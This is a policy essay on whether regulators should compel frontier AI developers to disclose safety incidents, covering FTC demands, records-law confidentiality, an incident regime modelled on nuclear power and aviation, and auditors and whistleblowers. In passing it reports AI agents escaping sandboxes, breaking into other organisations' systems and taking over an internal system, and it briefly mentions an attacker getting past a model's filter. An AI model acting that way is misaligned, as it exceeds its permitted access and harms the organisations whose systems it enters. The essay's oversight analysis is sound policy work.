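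The case ended before the appeals court ruled on the merits. In April 2026 the FTC moved to drop its appeal, saying it no longer needed the documents after settling with three advertising agencies, according to MLex's *US FTC moves to voluntarily dismiss appeal in Media Matters suit* (2026). Media Matters (2026) says the FTC was trying to avoid a loss. *FTC Settles With Watchdog Journalism Non-Profit "Media Matters For America"* (Bensur, 2026) reports that the two sides settled on 4 May, and that the FTC withdrew the demand and promised not to issue a comparable one. The 2025 order is therefore a preliminary decision that other companies can cite, but it does not establish how much evidence of retaliation is enough.

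Anthropic could try a similar argument, since it received a civil investigative demand from the FTC after publishing accounts of its incidents. It would have to show that the FTC acted because of what the company said. The agency could readily answer that it acted because Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's argument would be stronger if officials had attacked the company for its political views and spared a competitor with similar incidents.

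METR, the nonprofit evaluator that the FTC plans to question, has a separate protection. In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, decided unanimously on 29 April, the Supreme Court held that a state's subpoena for a nonprofit's donor information immediately injured its freedom of association, so the nonprofit could go to federal court without waiting for a state court to order compliance (Ropes & Gray, *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge*, 2026). King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) describes the ruling as a potentially powerful tool for anyone who receives a CID. It would help METR if the FTC asked who its donors were, but it would be much less useful to a developer asked for its hacking scores, because those reveal nothing about anyone's associations.

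### What protects the information afterwards

Section 6(f) of the FTC Act bars the agency from publishing trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Under the Trade Secrets Act, which applies across the federal government, an official who discloses a company's secrets without legal authority can be fined, jailed for up to a year and dismissed. The Act's wording refers to current federal officers and employees, so it may not deter someone who has left to work for a rival developer. Agencies should require departing staff to sign a separate agreement.

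Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in 2019, when it held that a company need not show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Information qualifies at least when the company keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A regulator should therefore make that promise in the order that compels disclosure.

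The FTC Act exempts material obtained through a civil investigative demand from Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests altogether. A 6(b) report written for a general study does not clearly get that exemption and would mainly depend on FOIA's Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. That could be a problem for dangerous information with little commercial value, such as the results of a nonprofit's test of a model's knowledge of pathogens. FOIA has no general exemption for information just because it is dangerous. To withhold it, the government would have to classify it, treat it as a law enforcement record or rely on a statute that specifically protects it. A law that compels capability reports should include such a protection.

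State public records laws vary. New York's general records law lets agencies withhold commercial information if releasing it would substantially injure a company's competitive position, a standard that is harder to meet than the federal test. This is one reason the specific confidentiality rules in California's and New York's AI laws are useful. But California can forward its incident reports to federal agencies, and a state exemption does not control what a federal agency releases.

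A promise of secrecy can also limit later disclosure. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government might owe a company compensation if it published trade secrets it had promised to keep confidential. It owed nothing for secrets that a company submitted knowing that the law allowed their disclosure. A legislature that wants to eventually publish some AI test results should say so before it collects them.

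Even good rules on public release leave several other ways for information to get out.

| Who might get it | What limits them | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | The FTC must tell the company when Congress asks for material marked confidential | Congress can still get the material, and its members cannot be sued for revealing it in debate |
| Other enforcement agencies | They must promise confidentiality and use the material for law enforcement | They can open their own cases |
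| People suing the company | Courts can restrict who sees sensitive documents | They can demand the company's own copies and records |
| Competitors | The FTC publishes only combined or anonymous figures | With few companies, a competitor may work out whose figures they are |
| Thieves | The agency's own security | Everything the agency stores |

The exception for Congress is old. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corporation*, which reached court in 1978, the FTC had promised companies confidentiality except for official requests from Congress and the courts, for which it offered ten days' notice "where possible". A new Congress plans to examine how AI companies disclose incidents, so developers should assume that a committee may see whatever they give the FTC.

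The Supreme Court once let the FTC obtain companies' own copies of their census forms, even though the Census Bureau had promised not to use the forms for regulation. Congress protected those copies in 1962, but the D.C. Circuit later held in the Line of Business litigation that the FTC could still require companies to answer the same questions again. Similarly, a law that made incident reports to NIST confidential would not stop another agency from demanding a company's copy or asking for the same facts, unless Congress prohibited both.

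The manufacturers in that case feared that competitors could break down published totals into individual companies' figures. The court thought the FTC's rules would prevent this, and with 450 companies they probably could. Totals for AI developers would be much easier to break down. If a published total covered only Google and Meta, each could subtract its own figure to get the other's.

Theft is the hardest of these risks to undo. A hostile government that stole one agency's file on several developers would learn which models were worth stealing and which safeguards had failed. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held security information the agency had required from chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they had taken the data but warned that they might have had access to it. The system still held the data even though Congress had let the law behind the programme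 expire six months earlier. An AI regulator should store as little as possible, set deletion dates and inspect the most dangerous records on isolated computers without copying them.

### One dangerous result

Suppose a developer tests whether an unreleased model helps people without scientific training complete a laboratory task useful for making a biological weapon. With the safeguards off, 12 of 20 volunteers who use the model succeed, compared with 4 of 20 who have only a search engine. The difference would be unlikely to arise by chance, but the groups are small, and success at one task does not mean that anyone could build a weapon.

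| Information | Regulator | Other developers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave substantial help in a biology test | Immediately | Soon, without the company's name | By release, or once safeguards are in place if that comes first |
| Success rates, group sizes and whether safeguards were on | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a short summary |
| Which laboratory steps the model helped with | Only a specialised agency | No | No |
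| Prompts and transcripts | Inspection on a secure computer | No | No |
| Safeguards the company added and how well they worked | Yes | Enough detail to copy a useful one | A general description |

The regulator needs to know quickly because it may have to stop a release or check that nobody can steal the model. If the FTC is studying whether developers test safely, the success rates and the company's response are relevant, but the laboratory steps are not. A specialised agency with biologists and a secure facility can judge whether the task was realistic and tell the FTC its conclusion.

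Other developers need enough information to run a similar test on their own models. The statement "A model substantially helped untrained people with a laboratory task" is probably enough. Omitting the company's name, even if competitors can guess it, avoids telling a thief outright which model to steal.

The public has a good claim to know that a company is selling a model that can give this kind of help when its safeguards fail. With the company's name, but without the laboratory details, people can ask whether the safeguards are adequate and business customers can decide whether to buy the model. A law requiring the summary would be easier to defend under the First Amendment than one requiring a warning that the model threatens humanity, because the summary consists of facts about a product.

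Delaying the public summary gives the developer time to fix its safeguards, but also a reason to keep calling the fix unfinished. A limit of, for example, 90 days would prevent an indefinite delay. The regulator could extend it only if it found in writing that publication would still make an attack easier.

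## The case for sector-wide compulsion, premise by premise

The argument for making every frontier developer disclose what it knows has five premises:

1. Developers hold safety information that governments need and lack.
2. Voluntary disclosure comes too late or leaves too much out.
3. Case investigations begin after suspected harm and cannot reveal patterns across companies.
4. Government agencies can understand what they compel and act on it.
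5. The benefits exceed the costs, which include the burden on companies, leaks, reduced testing and political misuse.

Regulators should therefore compel disclosure across the sector, through inquiries, standing reporting duties or both.

Someone could accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion, because outside auditors or protected whistleblowers might get governments the same information with less burden. Some premises also support one of the two instruments more than the other. Late disclosure is a reason for a standing duty, while the need to compare companies supports an inquiry more than a standing duty.

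### What developers know and governments do not

Anthropic largely concedes the first premise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and that of its own staff. Officials whom the company has not invited in start with a wider gap than the specialists it has. In Britain, Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting* urged the government to make sure it learned of new kinds of harm through a reporting system and "not through the news". The European Commission learned of some cases from the press despite having a reporting law.

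Governments can learn some things without compelling disclosure, by testing models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute does this, and an American agency with early access to a model can measure its hacking ability without relying on the developer's account. This works for models that developers hand over. But testing a model would not have revealed to Australian officials that an agent had entered the Medicare portal in June, or to anyone that OpenAI's staff had let a test continue after an alert.

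A government may not need all of this information. Hearing sooner about a false tip that a spam filter caught would probably not have changed any official decision. In the Medicare case, by contrast, the agency had a portal to secure and records to check. The premise is strongest for incidents with an identifiable victim and for the abilities of models that nobody outside the company has tested.

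### Companies that disclose on their own

One objection to the second premise is that companies disclosed several of the 2026 incidents themselves. Anthropic published its first three breaches six days after identifying them. It told the Philadelphia police about the homicide tip nine days after finding it, when California law would have allowed 15 days. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations.

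A legal duty might even have produced less disclosure. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for legislation that would give developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which it defines much as California does. The framework is broader than the state laws in one respect, because it counts the theft of model weights even if nobody gets hurt. But it would not have covered the visa applications or the homicide tip, both of which Anthropic later disclosed anyway.

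Most of the evidence for this objection comes from two companies, and even they disclosed most of what they found only after Hugging Face had gone public. The public knows far less about incidents at Google and Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has himself warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

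Selective disclosure can continue even when disclosure is compulsory. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the voluntary safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria to establish what each framework committed its company to. They point out that new laws increasingly base reporting requirements on these frameworks. Under such laws, a company with a vague framework will have less to report than one with a precise framework.

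### What a case investigation finds and misses

Suppose developer A announces that its agents escaped from their sandboxes 12 times, and developer B announces three escapes. An agency that picks its cases from the news would investigate A. But say A ran two million test sessions and searched all the transcripts, while B ran 200,000 and searched a tenth of them. A's rate would be six escapes per million sessions searched, and B's would be 150. Only an agency that asked both companies how many sessions they had searched would see that B probably had the bigger problem.

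When a failure has already happened at an identified company, a case investigation is a better tool than a 6(b) study. The FTC can question executives under oath about who saw an alert and what they did next, and the case can end in an order that forces the company to fix the problem, whereas a 6(b) study ends in a report.

Investigating a single accident can also change a whole industry. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) gives two examples from nuclear power. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started a research programme that led to new fire safety rules in 1980. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. The NRC did not need an industry survey to start either reform.

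But the NRC could impose its rules on every plant. An FTC settlement with OpenAI would bind only OpenAI, and other developers would read the published documents and decide whether to change anything. The third premise is therefore right about patterns, but it understates what a good investigation of a single case can do when the regulator has authority over the whole industry.

### A regime modelled on reactors, aircraft and laboratories

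Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wants to give an American agency that kind of authority over AI. His proposal works in five steps:

1. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the model poses no unacceptable risk of, for example, a major cyberattack or a biological weapon.
2. Any event that weakens a claim in that document counts as an incident.
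3. The developer notifies the agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, with a short account of what happened and what it has done so far.
4. The agency coordinates an emergency response if one is needed.
5. The agency may investigate the cause, with access to the model and the relevant records, and may order every relevant developer to improve its safety procedures.

Ortega imagines an attacker using a model to write convincing phishing emails to electricity grid employees. The attack weakens the developer's earlier claim that its safeguards would resist attempts to trick the model. The developer calls the agency six hours after discovering the attack, and the agency warns the grid. Three weeks later, investigators find that the attacker used a new trick to get past a filter. They turn the trick into tests that all developers must run before releasing a model. One report therefore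 leads to an industry-wide change that neither an FTC settlement nor California's law would bring about.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm, but an engineer on call may have no idea whether an odd event could plausibly bring down a water plant. Ortega's definition of an incident is meant to solve this problem by having the engineer compare the event with claims the company has already written down.

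Ortega admits that companies would then have a reason to claim as little as possible. He suggests that the agency review each document and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But deciding whether an event weakens a claim about "unacceptable" risk is nearly as hard as deciding what is plausible, so his suggestion brings back much of the vagueness he wanted to remove.

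He justifies borrowing from nuclear power, aviation and the life sciences by arguing that the worst events in all three, and soon in AI, could kill thousands of people quickly. Even if the worst cases are similar, reporting rules that work in those fields may not work in AI, so each comparison needs checking.

| Sector | Rule that Ortega cites | Closest AI event | Where the comparison weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
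| Nuclear power | Plants report certain failures of safety systems even if no accident was close | A sandbox left connected to the internet | Regulators can list a reactor's safety systems; AI developers have no agreed list |
| Life sciences | Laboratories report an organism's escape from containment within 24 hours, even if nobody came close to falling ill | An agent leaving its sandbox | Ortega's regime covers only publicly released systems |
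| Aviation | Operators report accidents, and some malfunctions, immediately | An agent damaging another organisation's system | A plane crash is hard to miss; a break-in by an agent can go unnoticed for months |

The nuclear comparison works well for near-misses. In 2024 a plant in Connecticut had to report that a secondary containment structure had been out of service for eight hours, although nothing suggested a meltdown was coming. A developer could report that a sandbox was open to the internet for eight hours, even if no agent left it. To make such reports routine, a regulator would first have to list the controls that matter, such as network isolation and monitoring.

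Aviation fits less well. The deadliest aviation event Ortega cites, the attacks of 11 September 2001, was deliberate. The deadliest accident he cites is the 1977 Tenerife collision, which killed 583 people. The disasters covered by aircraft accident reporting have therefore been much smaller than the ones he fears from AI, and there have been far more of them to learn from.

The laboratory comparison is the best of the three, and it exposes the largest gap in the proposal. Biologists have to report an escape from the laboratory even if no product is on sale. Ortega's paper covers only publicly released models, so it would not have applied to the research model behind most of the activity at Hugging Face. He notes that developers could in principle write the same kind of document for internal use. A simpler fix would be to require developers to report any containment failure, whatever they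 had claimed.

The sectors also divide the work differently. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and the FAA writes the rules. Ortega would let one agency do both, so a company would be explaining its mistakes to the officials who could order it to change.

### Whether agencies can use what they get

Ortega sets aside how developers should find incidents and whether the agency would have the technical skill to investigate them, but the fourth premise depends on both. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a federal plan that OpenAI published in June for similar gaps. The plan describes in some detail how federal law would override state law, but gives much less detail on measurement methods, definitions of thresholds and the institutions that would assess models. Policymakers would have to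 build much of that themselves, and the agencies now doing this work have few staff.

Companies can also write reports that satisfy the law and tell officials little. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, values the voluntary risk reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google have published, which often reveal things that embarrass the companies. But he doubts that a law could specify such reports in a way that is hard for an unwilling company to game. He cites Anthropic, which wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept another as its main safety policy. A separate compliance document need not be misleading, but a regulator who receives only that document may not see how the company makes its decisions.

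How much expertise an agency needs depends on what it plans to do with a report. It can pass a warning to a health agency with a phone and a list of contacts, but it needs specialists to judge whether a low score on a hacking test reflects a weak model or inadequate testing. A government could start passing on warnings now and begin assessing results as it hires specialists, although it would have little use at first for detailed reports on capabilities.

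Even well-understood reports may not change what anyone does. OpenAI's own staff knew in early July that agents had taken over an internal system, and the company resumed testing two days later. A summary sent to the government might not have stopped the testing either. The best evidence that disclosure can change behaviour is OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

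That announcement was public, but the reports that state laws require are confidential. California could have received the same account from OpenAI and filed it without Anthropic hearing about it. An agency can change other companies' conduct only if it promptly warns them, with names removed where necessary, or has the power to order changes.

### Burden, testing and politics

The direct burden of reporting is small for companies of this size. The Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that its proposed rule would take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year. Even at $200 an hour, that comes to $1 million, shared among up to 15 companies. Searching and storing transcripts would cost much more, but a company that runs agents with hacking skills should be doing much of that anyway.

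The possible losses are far larger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as badly behaved as the one at Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and potentially do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the damage were only $100 billion and a reporting regime cost $50 million a year, the regime would pay for itself by cutting the yearly chance of such an event by 0.05 percentage points. Amodei runs a company with a stake in how people see AI, and nobody has measured whether AI incident reports prevent anything. But the required reduction is so small that the cost to companies is a weak reason to reject the regime.

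Leaks and reduced testing are more serious objections because they could make a disaster more likely. A stolen file could reveal which safeguards failed, and a company that must report what it discovers has an incentive to test less.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed partial remedies. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, sets out OpenAI's view that the law should require developers to monitor for behaviour that violates human intent or established limits, and should tie that monitoring to clear disclosure rules. Anthropic would require large developers to test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research. This would prevent a company from avoiding a bad result by skipping the test, but the company could still test half-heartedly.

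The risk of political misuse is harder to estimate. If the government held a file on every developer, an unfriendly administration could use the files against any of them, and a friendly one could ignore what it found. Anthropic suggests several limits on a regulator's power to block dangerous models, including requiring the agency to go to court, to act only on listed violations, and to treat equally capable models alike. The same limits would suit demands for information, and a sector-wide duty makes equal treatment easier to check.

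### What the companies and the administration want

OpenAI asked for compulsion in September, when Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" of the handful of frontier laboratories, with incident reporting and independent assessment. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer would have to promptly notify in writing any organisation whose security controls its model had bypassed during development or testing, if the model had also materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. This would have covered the Hugging Face break-in but probably not the visa forms or the homicide tip, since neither is known to have involved bypassing anyone's security. OpenAI also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents but had not yet worked out which ones.

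Anthropic's policy position has moved from disclosure towards direct control. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company feared in 2023 and 2024 that detailed rules would miss the real dangers, so it supported transparency laws that would produce the evidence for better rules. By June 2026 he wanted an AI regulator similar to the FAA, with compulsory testing by outsiders and the power to keep a dangerous model off the market. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed legislation that would also require risk assessments and evaluators inside the companies. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that he would let the government temporarily halt the development of advanced systems and make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones.

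A power to halt development would help the government act on what it learns, which supports the fourth premise. But it would also discourage honest reports, because a developer will file more readily if it expects a phone call than if it expects to lose months of work.

PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that some experts and former government evaluators think the two companies are seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Both companies' proposals define an incident narrowly, which gives that suspicion some support. Other parts of Anthropic's plan fit it less well, since the company wants penalties that grow with a developer's worldwide revenue and says that complying with a federal law should not protect a developer from being sued.

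The Trump administration has a different priority. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the Super Intelligence Force he leads would assess the technology's risks while preventing overregulation that stifles innovation (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). A duty to report is compatible with that aim, because it does not stop a company from building or selling anything. Within a week of Clayton's remarks becoming public, the task force demanded incident reports, though it did not propose a law to back the demand.

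Critics of regulation share the worry about innovation, according to Revell (2026) in *Top AI companies call for safety measures*. Another objection, which Amodei associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated tradeoffs. This is a good reason to distrust detailed rules on how to train a model, but a poor reason to oppose disclosure, which can give regulators some of the information they lack.

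### Auditors, embedded evaluators and whistleblowers

Governments could also rely on other people to watch the companies.

| Source of information | What it can see | Who controls the access | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent auditor | The models, tests and documents it receives | The company, unless a law sets the terms | Events between audits |
| Embedded evaluator | Much of the company's daily internal work | The company, unless a law sets the terms | Whatever a small team has no time to read |
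| Whistleblower | What one employee knows | The employee | Incidents that nobody has noticed |
| Compelled report | Whatever the law asks for | The law | Incidents the company has not found or decides not to count |

Embedded evaluators come closest to replacing compelled reports. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what they cover. METR had worse terms when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, because it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post.

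The arrangement still depends on the company. METR cannot see customer data, so it would struggle to find an incident that happened while a customer was using Claude. It also cannot see legally privileged material, which could include an internal investigation run by lawyers. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need permission to publish. CNA notes concerns that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

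Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but bank supervisors answer to a regulator and the bank cannot replace them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". The team can use software to search records as large as the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider review, but six people can check only a small part of the results.

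Periodic audits have wide support among researchers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose many co-authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, argues for rigorous outside assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices. Anthropic concedes that there is not yet a mature set of independent evaluators. It also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which a company hires the least demanding evaluator. To prevent this, it suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high.

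Auditors and embedded evaluators would be most useful for checking compelled reports. If a developer told the government that it had searched all its transcripts and found four escapes, an evaluator with access to the records could repeat part of the search. Amodei's September plan already gives embedded evaluators the job of reporting incidents. A law could require them to report to a named agency as well as to the public, and bar companies from firing them for doing so.

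Whistleblowers help expose deliberate concealment, which the other three have the most trouble catching. In the earlier example of a company that cares only about money, a one-in-ten chance of discovery meant that the fine for hiding an incident had to exceed nine times the cost of reporting it. If protected employees raised that chance to one in two, the fine would only have to exceed the cost of reporting. California's $1 million maximum would then be enough to deter the company from hiding incidents that cost under $1 million to disclose, instead of only those that cost under about $111,000.

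California's protection covers only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Anthropic's framework would protect anyone who reports in good faith, including contractors, and would ban contracts that prevent such reports. Under it, an engineer at an outside testing firm who noticed an open sandbox could tell the government. But whistleblower protection works best alongside a reporting duty, because a duty gives an employee a clear violation to report. Without that duty, an engineer who reveals an unreported escape may be exposing something the company was legally allowed to keep secret.
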